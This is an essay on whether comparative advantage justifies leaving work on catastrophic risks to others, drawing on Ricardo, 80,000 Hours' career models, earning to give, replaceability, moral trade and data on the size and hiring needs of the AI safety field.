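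Ricardo noted that his argument depends on workers and capital mostly staying in their own country. If they could easily move from England to Portugal, it would be better to make both goods there. Since most don't move, English labour is best used on the good in which England's disadvantage is smallest. The condition holds even more strongly for individuals, because a brilliant researcher can't transfer her ability to a mediocre one or work two full-time jobs.

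In a footnote, Ricardo applied the idea to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth faster at hats and a third faster at shoes. If the slower man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a month, the faster one can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. For each pair of shoes he makes, the faster man gives up nine-tenths of a hat, while the slower man gives up a whole one. So the faster man should make the shoes and leave the hats to the slower man, even though the slower man is worse at making them.

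Many people find this hard to accept. Morales Meoqui (2023) recounts that a mathematician challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name a proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. Some thirty years later, the only one Samuelson could think of was comparative advantage. Morales Meoqui also argues that economists have misread Ricardo's four numbers since the mid-nineteenth century. In this reading, Ricardo only wanted to illustrate that labour doesn't determine the relative value of goods from different countries, and Portugal wasn't more productive than England. The usual arithmetic is sound whatever Ricardo meant by the numbers.

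The idea doesn't depend on trade either. In *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, Wentworth imagines the dictator of a few islands under embargo who wants to build as much as possible but has to feed the builders bananas. The dictator should assign banana growing to the people who give up the least building for each banana, even though nobody on the islands buys or sells anything. Mara's situation is closer to this than to Ricardo's example, because people trying to prevent a catastrophe share an aim and don't each have to benefit.

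### Being the best at something

A textbook example shows why the best person for a task often shouldn't do it. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, and Kaitlyn, the girl next door, would need four. In those two hours James could earn $30,000 by filming a commercial, while Kaitlyn could earn $50 at McDonald's in her four. James has the absolute advantage in mowing, but Kaitlyn should mow the lawn because she would give up only $50 in earnings and he would give up $30,000.

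James should still film the commercial even if he were the fastest mower in the world and many other celebrities earned as much from commercials as he does. He would then rank higher as a mower than as an actor, and might say he is best at mowing, but his ranking wouldn't change what he or Kaitlyn would give up by mowing the lawn.

Careers advisers often talk about *personal fit*, which 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) defines as how productive someone would be in a job compared with others likely to take it. By this measure James is a superb fit for mowing, but comparative advantage also depends on what he and the other candidates could do instead.

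Mara could make the same mistake about her own job. Perhaps nobody in the world is better at tuning her employer's peculiar database. She might conclude that her comparative advantage is in databases and that somebody else should work for the pandemic charity. But the charity may badly need a merely competent engineer, while her employer's customers would hardly notice if the database ran a little slower. In that case she would give up very little by leaving. (If her present work were very valuable, it would still be a separate question whether that excused her from contributing to prevention.)

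### One place in each job

80,000 Hours applied the idea to moral work with a simple model. Carlie and Dave each have to choose between research and outreach, and would do the following amounts of good:

| | Research | Outreach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both jobs have room for any number of people, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11, and each can choose without considering the other.

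Suppose instead that a second person in the same job would add nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than he is at both. Moving from outreach to research lowers his output by 3 units, but would lower hers by 5.

Dave is half as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach, so his comparative advantage is in outreach. If he had gone by personal fit, he would have wrongly chosen research.

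Ricardo's method would also have given the wrong answer here. Carlie gives up 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave gives up 4, so by that method she should be the researcher. The method works when people can divide their time freely and need certain amounts of each product. But Carlie and Dave each have to fill a whole job, and the group wants the largest total, so it should compare how many units each would lose by moving. 80,000 Hours uses a broader definition that covers both cases. It defines a person's comparative advantage as the job in which she would do the most good, taking into account the possibility of coordinating with others.

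The answer also depends on how the two jobs combine. Suppose research is useless unless someone publicises it, and outreach is useless without research to publicise, so the good they do is research multiplied by outreach. With Dave as the researcher the result is 1 × 7 = 7, but with Carlie it is 2 × 4 = 8, so they should swap. 80,000 Hours did the same calculation with 3 instead of 4 for Dave's outreach, and Dave remained the better choice for research, by 7 to 6. In practice nobody knows such numbers precisely, so when the totals are this close Carlie and Dave might as well take the jobs they prefer.

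### Who should earn to give

*Earning to give* means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The alternative is *direct work*, a job that is itself meant to do good. Another of 80,000 Hours' examples shows why the people with the highest earning power aren't always the ones who should earn to give.

A community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each direct worker costs $2 in salary.

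| | Value of direct work | Donation if earning to give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Each Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all the Daves earn to give, they donate $60. That pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work, which produces 90 units of value. Suppose instead that 20 Carlies earn to give. They donate $80, enough to pay the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce only (10 × 3) + (30 × 1) = 60 units. The Daves should earn the money, although each earns half as much as a Carlie would, because a Dave gives up only 0.5 units of direct work for every dollar he donates, while a Carlie gives up 0.75.

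A large enough difference in pay would reverse this. If each Carlie could donate $12, nine of them would raise $108, more than enough to pay the other 51 people. Those 51 would produce (21 × 3) + (30 × 1) = 93 units, slightly more than the 90 produced when the Daves earn.

So even a very high salary doesn't prove that someone's comparative advantage is in earning money to donate. In 2018, 80,000 Hours knew of people in direct work who could have donated more than $500,000 a year. Someone who could donate $200,000 might still have a comparative advantage in direct work if those around her could earn far more and wouldn't do the direct work any better.

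Mara could be in this position. She is a good engineer and would be only average at running a charity's office, so personal fit favours engineering. She could donate $30,000 a year from her current salary. The only other candidate to run the office would be no better at it than she is, but could donate $80,000 a year by working in finance. If Mara takes the office job, the charity gets the same quality of management and $50,000 more a year than if the other candidate took it. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* makes the same point with a similar example.

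The founders of 80,000 Hours faced a choice like this. Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt could each have run the organisation or earned to give. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more. Todd writes in *How can we best work together as a community* that Matt became one of its largest early donors and helped to start several other charities. Todd thinks 80,000 Hours would never have existed if both had earned to give, and would have grown more slowly if both had worked there, though nobody can check this. Their comparison was unusually easy to make because there were only two people and two jobs, and each man knew the other well.

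### When the conditions fail

Comparative advantage matters only if jobs have limited room or depend on one another. Room is limited when each extra worker adds less than the one before, which economists call *diminishing returns*. Jobs that make each other more valuable, like research and outreach in the multiplied example, are *complementary*. If neither condition holds, everyone can take the job in which they do the most good, as Carlie and Dave did when both jobs had unlimited places.

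Diminishing returns may be too small to matter in a large field, where the 5,001st worker adds almost as much as the 5,000th. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure about this, but thought comparative advantage might matter more in small teams. Some work has increasing returns. If the value of each kind of work were the square of the total effort people put into it, Carlie and Dave would produce 11² = 121 by doing outreach together, but at most 7² + 1² = 50 by splitting up.

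People also have to respond to one another's choices. Suppose Dave takes the outreach place whatever Carlie does. She would add nothing by joining him, so she should do research and add 2. The total is then 6 instead of 8, but neither can raise it alone. If Dave moved to research while Carlie was still there, nobody would be doing outreach, so they would have to agree to swap.

Often Carlie can't be sure what Dave will do. Suppose she has to choose before he does. If she chooses research, he will do outreach, and the total will be 6. If she chooses outreach, the total will be 8 if he does research, but only 4 if he insists on outreach too. When the chance that he does research is *p*, she can expect a total of

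8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*,

which is more than 6 only if *p* is more than one half. If she thinks Dave is stubborn, she should take the job she is worse at.

How well people respond depends on whether they hear what others need, are willing to act on it, and agree about what is worth doing. People who disagree can still coordinate. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that effective altruists should be willing to work on causes they don't find compelling if their comparative advantage within the community lies there. Suppose Mara thinks pandemics are the greater danger but would be more useful working on nuclear weapons, while an acquaintance has the opposite opinion and the opposite skills. If each worked on the danger the other fears most, there would be more progress on both. But they have no enforceable contract, and if the acquaintance quits after a year, Mara is left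 working on the problem she considers less important.

Finally, there must be a mismatch between people's skills and the work that needs doing. Imagine a community with 50 places in research and 50 in operations, the work of keeping an organisation running. If 50 members are best at research and 50 at operations, everyone can do what they are best at. If 70 are best at research, 20 of them should work in operations, preferably those who would lose least by switching. In 2018, 80,000 Hours thought effective altruism had this kind of mismatch, with unusually many philosophers and too few people suited to operations.

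A mismatch can arise even if everyone has the same skills. If Carlie and Dave would both do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, and each job has one place, one of them should still do research, and the total is 9 whichever of them does.

### What prices do, and what people can do without them

In a market, people can follow their comparative advantage without knowing what it is. In another of Ricardo's examples, a cask of wine costs £50 in England and £45 in Portugal, and a certain quantity of cloth costs £45 in England and £50 in Portugal. A merchant can make £5 by shipping either one to the country where it costs more, without knowing how many men it took to make. If the English discovered a better way of making wine and its price there fell to £45, he would stop importing it, and English producers would move some of their money from cloth into wine.

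Prices also make the idea usable when there are many people and many jobs. A reader of Wentworth's essay thought the concept gives very weak career advice when there are more than two goods, and asked for a general rule. Wentworth replied with an example in which an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a banana 3. Someone who could grow one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana with the same effort should grow oranges, because they bring in 2, while apples bring in 1 and bananas 0.75. She doesn't need to compare herself with every other grower, since the prices already reflect what others can produce.

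Wages guide workers in much the same way. If hospitals are short of nurses and offer higher pay, the people who give up least by becoming nurses are the most likely to switch.

Mara has no such guide to the value of prevention. If she helps to prevent a pandemic, the billions of people who benefit won't pay her, and most will never know she helped. An online casino might offer her three times a charity's salary, but that offer reflects how much gamblers spend and is little help in judging which job does more good. A charity's salaries depend largely on what its donors will give and what its staff will accept.

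Some effective altruists have proposed creating a market for good deeds. People who had done something valuable would sell *certificates of impact* to donors, so doing more good would pay better. 80,000 Hours thinks this might work better than the way donors fund charities now, but sees many complications. One difficulty is that buyers would need to know roughly what a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth, and Thorstad and his critics disagree about that by a factor of more than a thousand.

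For now, Mara has to ask people. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a hiring manager how large a yearly donation the organisation would want in place of a particular worker, how that figure compares with the one for the next-best candidate, and what that candidate would otherwise do. Suppose a charity values Mara's work at $90,000 a year and that of its next-best candidate at $70,000. She seems to add only $20,000, which is less than the $30,000 she could donate by staying in her present job. But if she takes the charity's job, the other candidate is free to work elsewhere. If he then does work worth $50,000 for a hospital, she adds

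$90,000 − $70,000 + $50,000 = $70,000,

and should take the job. If he would do nothing useful instead, she should stay where she is and donate. People who say "I shouldn't take this job, because someone else will" usually forget to count what that other person could do.

Mara can seldom answer these questions on her own, because she doesn't know who else has applied. It's better to apply, tell the charity what she would do otherwise, and let it choose. She should also be careful about whom she compares herself with. If all her friends are engineers, she may think engineers are common even though the charities she wants to help can't find any.

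80,000 Hours published its notes on Carlie and Dave in August 2018. It described itself as "pretty uncertain" about many of the findings, and its claims about which skills were scarce are now too old to rely on. But it hasn't dropped the idea, and its *Personal fit* page still listed the notes as a highlight in 2026. *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of its current career guide, presents earning to give as one of five approaches and tells readers to choose the one that lets them contribute most. Another chapter, *How to find the right career for you*, advises readers to start by ranking their options by fit, however uncertainly, and then to test them.

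This is compatible with the 2018 notes, which also advised readers to start with the job in which they would do the most good if nobody else changed plans, and to adjust that choice only as far as they had evidence about other people. If Mara knows nothing about the other candidates, personal fit and the importance of the work are the best guides she has. She should give comparative advantage more weight if she learns, for example, that the charity has had no other applicants for six months.

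## Whether comparative advantage can justify stepping back

Comparative advantage gives Mara a new answer to her friend. She might say:

1. I should contribute where I add most, given what other people are doing.
2. My comparative advantage lies outside work on this risk.
3. So I serve our shared aim better by doing something else.
4. So I may leave the risk to others.

Comparative advantage is a better reason for stepping back than "others are on it", because it would still apply if the others were struggling. But it justifies switching to other useful work, not doing nothing. Suppose four friends rent a cottage and one of them is a terrible cook. He should leave the cooking to the others and wash up. Being bad at cooking doesn't justify watching television while the others do all the chores.

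Comparative advantage is a principle for dividing up a job among people who each do some part of it. In Ricardo's example, England leaves the winemaking to Portugal but ships cloth in return. If the English kept all their cloth, their skill at weaving would do nothing for the Portuguese. Likewise, Mara serves the shared aim by doing something else only if some of the benefit reaches the people preventing the catastrophe. Even then, she may step back only from the direct work, because her other work is how she contributes.

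How much they benefit depends on what she does instead. She might earn money and give it away, work on a different serious problem, do an ordinary useful job, or get on with her private life.

### Paying someone else to do the work

Earning to give has the clearest link to the shared aim. MacAskill (2013) makes the best-known case for it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. In his example, Sophie, a new graduate, could earn $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career and give away two-thirds of it. Either way she would live on $50,000, but by donating she would fund two charity workers instead of being one herself. She could also fund the best charity even if it wouldn't hire her, and easily redirect her money if she changed her mind about what matters most.

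MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for a charity. He assumed that her donations could fund two workers, that they would go to a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half of the good she did as a charity worker would have happened without her, which gives 2 × 10 × 2 = 40. Most of this comes from the factor of ten. If she could get a job at the better charity, the figure would fall to 4.

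Mara can do a similar calculation. Suppose that direct work at a pandemic charity would reduce the risk by 3 units a year, after allowing for what it costs to employ her. A gift of $150,000 would pay for a researcher who would reduce it by 5 units. To match her own 3 units she would have to give

(3 ÷ 5) × $150,000 = $90,000

a year. She can afford $30,000 on her present salary, which buys only 1 unit, so on these figures she should take the job.

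In rough notes, Paul Christiano (2013) reached the same test by different reasoning. He advised people to compare themselves with whoever their money would hire. Mara should earn and give only if that person achieves more for each dollar of pay than she would for each dollar of donations she gave up. The researcher costs $30,000 a unit. If Mara could donate $120,000, each unit of her own work would cost $40,000 in lost donations, so she should pay the researcher.

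Christiano thought this comparison was easier to get right than two separate estimates. People who overrate their abilities will probably overrate both what they could earn and what they could do for a charity, so the errors partly cancel. The comparison also made him suspicious of a popular argument for earning to give, which held that a talented graduate could expect to earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, enough to employ several researchers for life. Christiano asked why equally talented researchers would settle for several times less. Perhaps the graduate has overestimated those earnings, or the research is harder than it looks. Good researchers often accept low pay because they love the work, but then a donor needs to offer them both a salary and a job they would love.

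*Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* also suggests that someone who could earn around $500,000 a year in finance without a special gift for it might do more good directly than the two or three typical charity workers she could fund. Only about 1% of Americans earn that much, so she must have abilities that are valuable elsewhere.

Some people do have a comparative advantage in earning, and Christiano described how to recognise them. Their skills may be of little use for the problem. They may get as much satisfaction from donating as others get from doing the work. They may be willing to work 80-hour weeks in a field that pays especially well for such hours. Or they may be willing to donate to a cause most of whose other supporters would work for low pay but wouldn't give money. Mara can check whether any of these is true of her. A good salary isn't enough, because the people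 she would be hiring might be able to earn one too.

The job that pays for the donations may add to the danger. Suppose a careless virus laboratory offers Mara enough to donate $150,000 a year, which would reduce the risk by 5 units. Her work there would add 6 units of risk, but if she refused, someone else would take the job and add 5. MacAskill argued that a morally controversial job can be the better choice in cases like this, at least if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. By that reasoning, Mara is responsible only for the 1 unit of risk she adds beyond what her replacement would, so she does 5 − 1 = 4 units of good, but if she is responsible for all the risk she creates, the total is 5 − 6 = −1.

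80,000 Hours once used the same reasoning as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, but later withdrew it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd accepted that "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse for doing harm. He added that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, and encourage others to do the same.

### What would have happened without her

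Mara's figure of $90,000 assumes that nobody else would have done her job or funded the researcher. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would happen otherwise, and it may be much smaller than what the person seems to achieve.

Suppose there was an even chance that another donor would have paid for the researcher. Mara's $150,000 then buys only 2.5 units on average, less than the 3 she would achieve by working. But the charity might otherwise hire someone who achieves 2.8 units, in which case Mara would add only 0.2 by taking the job. A gift of $6,000 would achieve as much, and the $30,000 she can already afford would achieve five times as much.

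| What would happen without Mara | Units her direct work adds | Yearly gift that would match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody does the job or funds the researcher | 3 | $90,000 |
| Nobody does the job, but there is an even chance that someone funds the researcher | 3 | $180,000 |
| Someone else does the job and achieves 2.8 units, but nobody funds the researcher | 0.2 | $6,000 |

So the right choice for Mara can depend entirely on facts about people she has never met. This is why effective altruists have argued so much about *replaceability*, the extent to which someone else would achieve the same results in a person's place.

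MacAskill thought that charity workers are usually easy to replace. If Sophie would save ten lives a week in a charity job and the next candidate would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. Donors are much harder to replace, because whoever took the high-paying job instead of Sophie would probably give little away.

But this comparison leaves out what happens to the other candidate. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called it the "Simple Analysis" and replaced it with one that follows the whole chain of replacements. Suppose Mara takes the job and the other candidate goes to a hospital post that would have stayed empty, where he achieves 2 units. Her choice then adds 2.2 units, and she would need to give $66,000 to match that. If he instead takes the hospital post from someone else, she has to ask where that person goes.

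In 2015 Todd apologised that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented replaceability in a misleadingly simple way. He feared that this had put people off taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. He wrote that employers sometimes can't find anyone else suitable, and that the best candidate may be far better than the next best. If someone achieves a large benefit, their contribution is still large even if half of that benefit would have happened anyway. Christiano's notes add that a weaker employee may need as much managing and training as a better one, so someone two-thirds as productive can be worth much less than two-thirds as much.

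Following the chain doesn't always favour taking the job. *Replaceability with differing priorities* observes that the people Mara displaces may have different priorities from hers. If the other candidate goes to work protecting elephants, he may do a lot of good, but Mara has still reduced pandemic risk by only 0.2 units. That would again be a reason for her to give money instead.

Donations can be replaceable too. In 2015, Todd still maintained that the gifts of someone who donates 30% or more of their income are "not at all replaceable", because so few people give that much. He was probably right that the money would not otherwise have gone to charity, but another donor might still have funded the researcher. 80,000 Hours later acknowledged that if one donor in a close community leaves a gap, others will probably fill it in time.

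The donors whom Mara saves from filling the gap can spend their money on something else. If that would be a project worth 4 units, her $150,000 achieves

(0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 4) = 4.5 units

on average, and the gift needed to match her direct work falls from $180,000 to $100,000. She has to treat jobs and donations alike. It would be a mistake to assume that the charity can easily find another engineer but could never find another donor.

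### Working on a different problem

Mara might instead be more useful preventing nuclear war. If she leaves pandemic work for that reason, the people still doing it get nothing from her new job unless she arranges a trade.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) studies exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul eats meat and cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

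Mara could make a similar deal with a donor who cares most about nuclear war. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* suggests that a donor could make up for someone's move by giving money to the cause she leaves. Suppose Mara would achieve 3 units against pandemics, and the donor would pay $120,000 a year to have her work on preventing nuclear war instead. If he gives that money to pandemic research and it buys 4 units, the pandemic work gains 1 unit overall, and the donor gets an engineer he thinks is worth the money.

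Payments like this can also make possible a collaboration that would otherwise not happen. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on a Sunday afternoon, though each would rather work alone on her own project than join the other's. If the opportunity came up every week, they could alternate between projects. If it came up only once, they could toss a coin, or one could join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity of her choice.

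Such deals require two kinds of trust. Mara has to know that the donor is paying, which she can check from his receipts, and that he wouldn't have given the money to pandemic research anyway, which is much harder to check. If he would have, her move has gained nothing for that research. Ord thinks that contracts do little to solve this second problem, and that it is smallest in short arrangements between friends or people of known character. Victoria and Paul ask each other once a year how they are keeping to their deal, and either can end it at any time.

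Even if there is no trade, Mara can still say that her aim was always to reduce catastrophic risks in general, and that her work on nuclear weapons serves that aim directly. 80,000 Hours makes this argument about someone with a medical background who thinks AI is a greater danger than pandemics. That person may do more to protect humanity by working on pandemics, because few others with the same goal have medical knowledge. Greg Lewis, who trained as a doctor, chose to work on biological risks partly for this reason.

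Mara could describe her aim even more broadly, as helping other people, and fight malaria. She could defend this by saying that the duty to help may let her choose whom to help, which is a respectable defence. But her friend can ask how the good she does against malaria compares with what she could do about pandemics, and she can't answer that just by knowing her comparative advantage in preventing pandemics.

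### Ordinary work and private life

Mara's comparative advantage may be in her current job. Virus researchers need bread, trains and software, so anyone with a useful job might claim to support them.

The claim is true, but the support is tiny. Suppose a country spends one ten-thousandth of its income on preventing catastrophes. Someone whose work is worth $100,000 a year then supports about $10 of prevention, which at Mara's prices buys 0.0003 units. Even that probably overstates her contribution, because if she left, her employer would soon find someone to do most of her work. A few ordinary jobs contribute far more. A childminder who looks after a virologist's twins may be the only reason the virologist can work full time. Mara would have to show that something similar was true of her.

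Ordinary work is still worthwhile. MacAskill accepts that even if his argument convinced everyone, the world would need farmers and train drivers. A good teacher helps hundreds of children, but she can't count teaching them as her contribution to preventing a pandemic.

Comparative advantage does even less to justify stepping back for someone who wants to spend her time with her family or learn the cello. She may have every right to do so. Most philosophers allow people to give their own projects some extra weight, and parents owe their children time that nobody else can give. If Mara has a reason of this kind, she should give her friend that reason instead of appealing to comparative advantage.

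Rest is different if it lets an exhausted researcher recover and go back to work, because it then serves the shared aim.

### Estimates that favour staying put

Mara likes her job, so she will probably be tempted to accept estimates that favor keeping it. Suppose she expects a promotion that would let her give $100,000 a year, which is more than the $90,000 she thinks would match direct work. If she has underestimated herself and would achieve 4 units at the charity, she would need to give $120,000 to match it. If the promotion never comes, she will go on giving $30,000.

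Her plans may also change. MacAskill discusses three ways in which earning to give can fail. People may burn out in a job they dislike, they may never get the well-paid job in the first place, or they may pick up their colleagues' values and keep the money. Suppose Mara promises $150,000 a year, but in any given year there is a 40% chance that she gives nothing. On average she gives

0.6 × $150,000 = $90,000,

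which only just matches her direct work. MacAskill suggests announcing the plan so widely that it would be embarrassing to drop it, or even signing a legally binding deed. He also suggests trying a lucrative career for a year or two to find out how serious the risks are, since it is fairly easy to move from there to a charity.

It helps to ask someone who doesn't share her bias. The charity could tell her whether it would rather have her or a particular sum of money, but Christiano noticed that it is biased towards hiring her, because it would then be sure of her work, whereas she might donate elsewhere or stop giving. He thought it would be more useful to find out about the charity's marginal hire, the person it would only just be willing to take on, and how well that person suits the job compared with her. The charity knows much more about that than she does, though she knows more about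 her own prospects.

### If everyone reasons the same way

If every engineer who worries about pandemics decided to earn money and donate it, pandemic charities would have plenty of money but few committed people to hire. They could recruit people who don't care about pandemics, but would probably get less for their money.

So Mara's decision should depend on what the others are doing. Christiano considered a case where more people want to work on a project than there are funders to pay them. Some of them have to earn money for the project instead, and they should be the ones with the greatest comparative advantage in earning. If the project needs two workers for each funder, the top third should earn. In a group of 30, Mara should earn if she is among the ten who would give up the least direct work for each dollar they could donate. If 25 of the 30 are already earning to give, she has good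 reason to think the group has too many funders.

Mara might offer to give money only if nobody else does, to avoid waste. 80,000 Hours warns that when many donors do this, each waits in the hope that another will pay, while the charity's leaders spend months raising money instead of doing their jobs. If all 30 are waiting, her offer has so far contributed nothing.

### When the best role is also the comfortable one

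Some people distrust appeals to comparative advantage because those who make them so often conclude that they should keep a pleasant, well-paid job. They contrast this with Second World War conscientious objectors such as the 36 Americans who volunteered for a University of Minnesota experiment in 1944. Researchers half-starved these men for six months to learn how to treat famine victims after the war, so nobody could say they had refused to fight because they wanted an easy life.

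Their hunger was useful because doctors learned from it. Taking a miserable job and achieving nothing in it helps nobody, and if Mara really does more good from a comfortable office, her comfort is no objection to her staying there. But it is a reason to check her figures again. She could ask whether she would accept the same calculation if it meant taking a job she hated. According to MacAskill, Friedrich Engels did something similar, working in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing costs.

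Comfort also matters because of fairness. Suppose the charity has a good second candidate, so that Mara's $6,000 donation would do as much good as taking the job herself. A colleague who does go to work for the charity takes a pay cut of $60,000, ten times what Mara gives up. If each person's fair share depends on how much she gives up, Mara has done only a small part of hers.

She can use the break-even figure to compare how much good each way of helping does, but not to work out how much help she owes. If the duty to help requires her to give a tenth of her income, she has to give it even if many good engineers apply to the charity. If the duty requires no more than that, she doesn't have to give $90,000 just because that would do as much good as a job she was never obliged to take.

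### Caring as a scarce advantage

Mara's concern is one reason for her to do the work herself. Christiano thought it was hard to pay people to do well at something they don't care about. Someone who cares tends to be more creative and flexible, and to work harder in ways a manager can't monitor. For this reason, and because of his doubts about high earners, he tentatively concluded that effective altruists undervalued direct work. He recommended it to people who weren't particularly suited to a lucrative career.

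Suppose Mara would achieve 3 units a year working at the charity. Her colleague Owen is equally skilled but indifferent, and he would achieve 2, because he would do what his manager asked but never wonder why one hospital's reports had stopped arriving. Either could instead give $30,000, which buys 1 unit. Together they achieve 4 units if Mara works and Owen gives, but only 3 if Owen works and Mara gives. So Mara should do the work and Owen should give the money.

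Owen's indifference means he would be more useful as a donor than as an employee, but it doesn't reduce what he owes. He probably won't give anything, but that hardly helps Mara's case for stepping back, since she would still achieve 3 units by working and only 1 by giving.

Caring also affects what her money can buy. If $150,000 would hire only an indifferent researcher who achieves 3 units instead of 5, she would have to give the whole $150,000 to match her own work. But her caring no longer gives her this advantage if the charity already has a queue of committed applicants it can't afford to hire. The charity then needs money more than committed people, so someone who is good at earning should probably earn.

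### What she still owes

Suppose Mara has checked her figures and found that the charity does have an excellent second candidate. She stays in her present job and gives $30,000 a year. She has a good reason to leave the direct work to others, but only while she keeps giving, just as the man in the cottage can refuse to cook only while he keeps washing up. She could contribute something other than money, such as repairing the charity's database at weekends, as long as the charity needs it.

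Her comparative advantage may also change, because it depends on who else is available. A reader of *Comparative advantage in the talent market* described someone who is better at research than operations but takes an operations job because few others can do it. A few years later, someone better at operations arrives, but by then the first person finds it hard to return to research. Another reader replied that the organisation at least had good operations staff in the meantime.

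Christiano expected a change in the opposite direction. When a charity is new, very committed people may compete to work for it. As it grows, it may have to hire people who care less, and someone like Mara would then be a more valuable employee. So it could make sense for her to earn now and do direct work later.

That plan works only if she can still change jobs when the time comes. She should keep up the skills the charity would need, and hesitate before taking on a mortgage she can pay only from her present salary. She could also tell the charity, without promising anything, that she would consider a post it couldn't fill.

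She should review her figures about once a year, as Victoria and Paul do with their deal. Her donations buy 1 unit and she would achieve 3 by working, so if nothing else has changed, direct work becomes the better choice if the next-best candidate would achieve less than 2. She can't measure this exactly, but she can ask the charity who has applied lately and whether it is short of money or people. If the engineer's post has been empty since the spring, she can no longer say that she is more useful where she is.

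## Applying the argument to work on AI risk today

Mara has thought mostly about pandemics, but her 1 in 20 also covers advanced AI. People in her circles argue more about who should work on AI than about who should work on any other risk. She can check whether "others are on it" for AI, because several people have counted the workers, the applicants and some of the money.

### How many people work on it

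The most detailed count of people working on AI safety is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the number of full-time workers at each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. He counted technical workers, who study AI systems themselves, separately from non-technical workers, who deal with policy, governance and advocacy.

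| | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The 2025 total is about one person in every seven million. It is a rough figure, since McAleese calls each final estimate "an intuitive guess". Readers thought he had missed people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and one suspected he was undercounting technical workers by 50% to 100%.

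The table probably exaggerates the growth. An increase from 100 to 500 in three years is 71% a year, but McAleese's own models give about 30% a year for non-technical work and 21% for technical work. Part of the rise must come from better counting. At the models' rates, the field would have had about 1,400 people by September 2026.

So other people are working on AI risk, but not many. McAleese compared the field with the human genome project, which he thought had about 3,000 researchers, and suggested that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Mara can't tell from either point whether the field needs her in particular.

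Much of the money comes from a small group of donors. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that the largest well-known donor, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Mara's $30,000 is about a seven-thousandth of that $205 million, so it would add little to a project that Coefficient Giving is keen to support. Her money could matter much more to a group that the big donors turn down for reasons she doesn't share.

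### Crowded ways in

The best-known way into the field is MATS, a fellowship that pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. According to Transformer, applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now nearly as selective as Harvard, which admits around 4% of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If 5% of applicants got in, 120 places would mean 2,400 applicants, more than the whole field employs. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year and has added a track for people who want to found organisations (MATS, 2026).

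If Mara narrowly won a place, the person she displaced would probably have done nearly as well. She therefore shouldn't value the place too highly, but this is a poor reason not to apply, because MATS will choose her only if it thinks she is better than the applicants it rejects. If MATS is wrong, she probably won't be able to tell.

In 2022 some effective altruists argued that poor fit was rarely a good reason to stay out of AI. They said the field could use project managers, psychologists and even novelists, so most biologists who cared about the far future should switch to it. They were right that many kinds of work are useful, but the field may not have a vacancy for everyone who could do that work.

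Many people have since found this out for themselves. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026) asks why strong candidates still can't get jobs. It complains that the call for more people doesn't match the situation as its author sees it, with a few elite posts and most people having to help indirectly. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a post requires, and that organisations that need more people may not have enough managers to take them on.

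Suppose a manager can supervise six researchers, and an organisation has five managers and 40 people who want to do research. Only 30 of them can work. Another manager would raise that number to 36, while another applicant wouldn't change it. MATS needs far more supervision per researcher, with 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so each extra mentor makes room for only about one more fellow.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because the people hiring don't know them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of unsuitability than it feels, because it may only show that nobody in the field has heard of the applicant.

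### Posts that are hard to fill

Employers mostly report a shortage of experienced people. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which organisations had the most trouble finding senior managers and operations staff, such as chief operating officers and chiefs of staff. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers similarly said they wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risk.

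Job advertisements fit this pattern. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Postings for leadership roles most often listed management together with operations, strategy or policy, and seldom listed research skills. AI companies often sought experts in information security.

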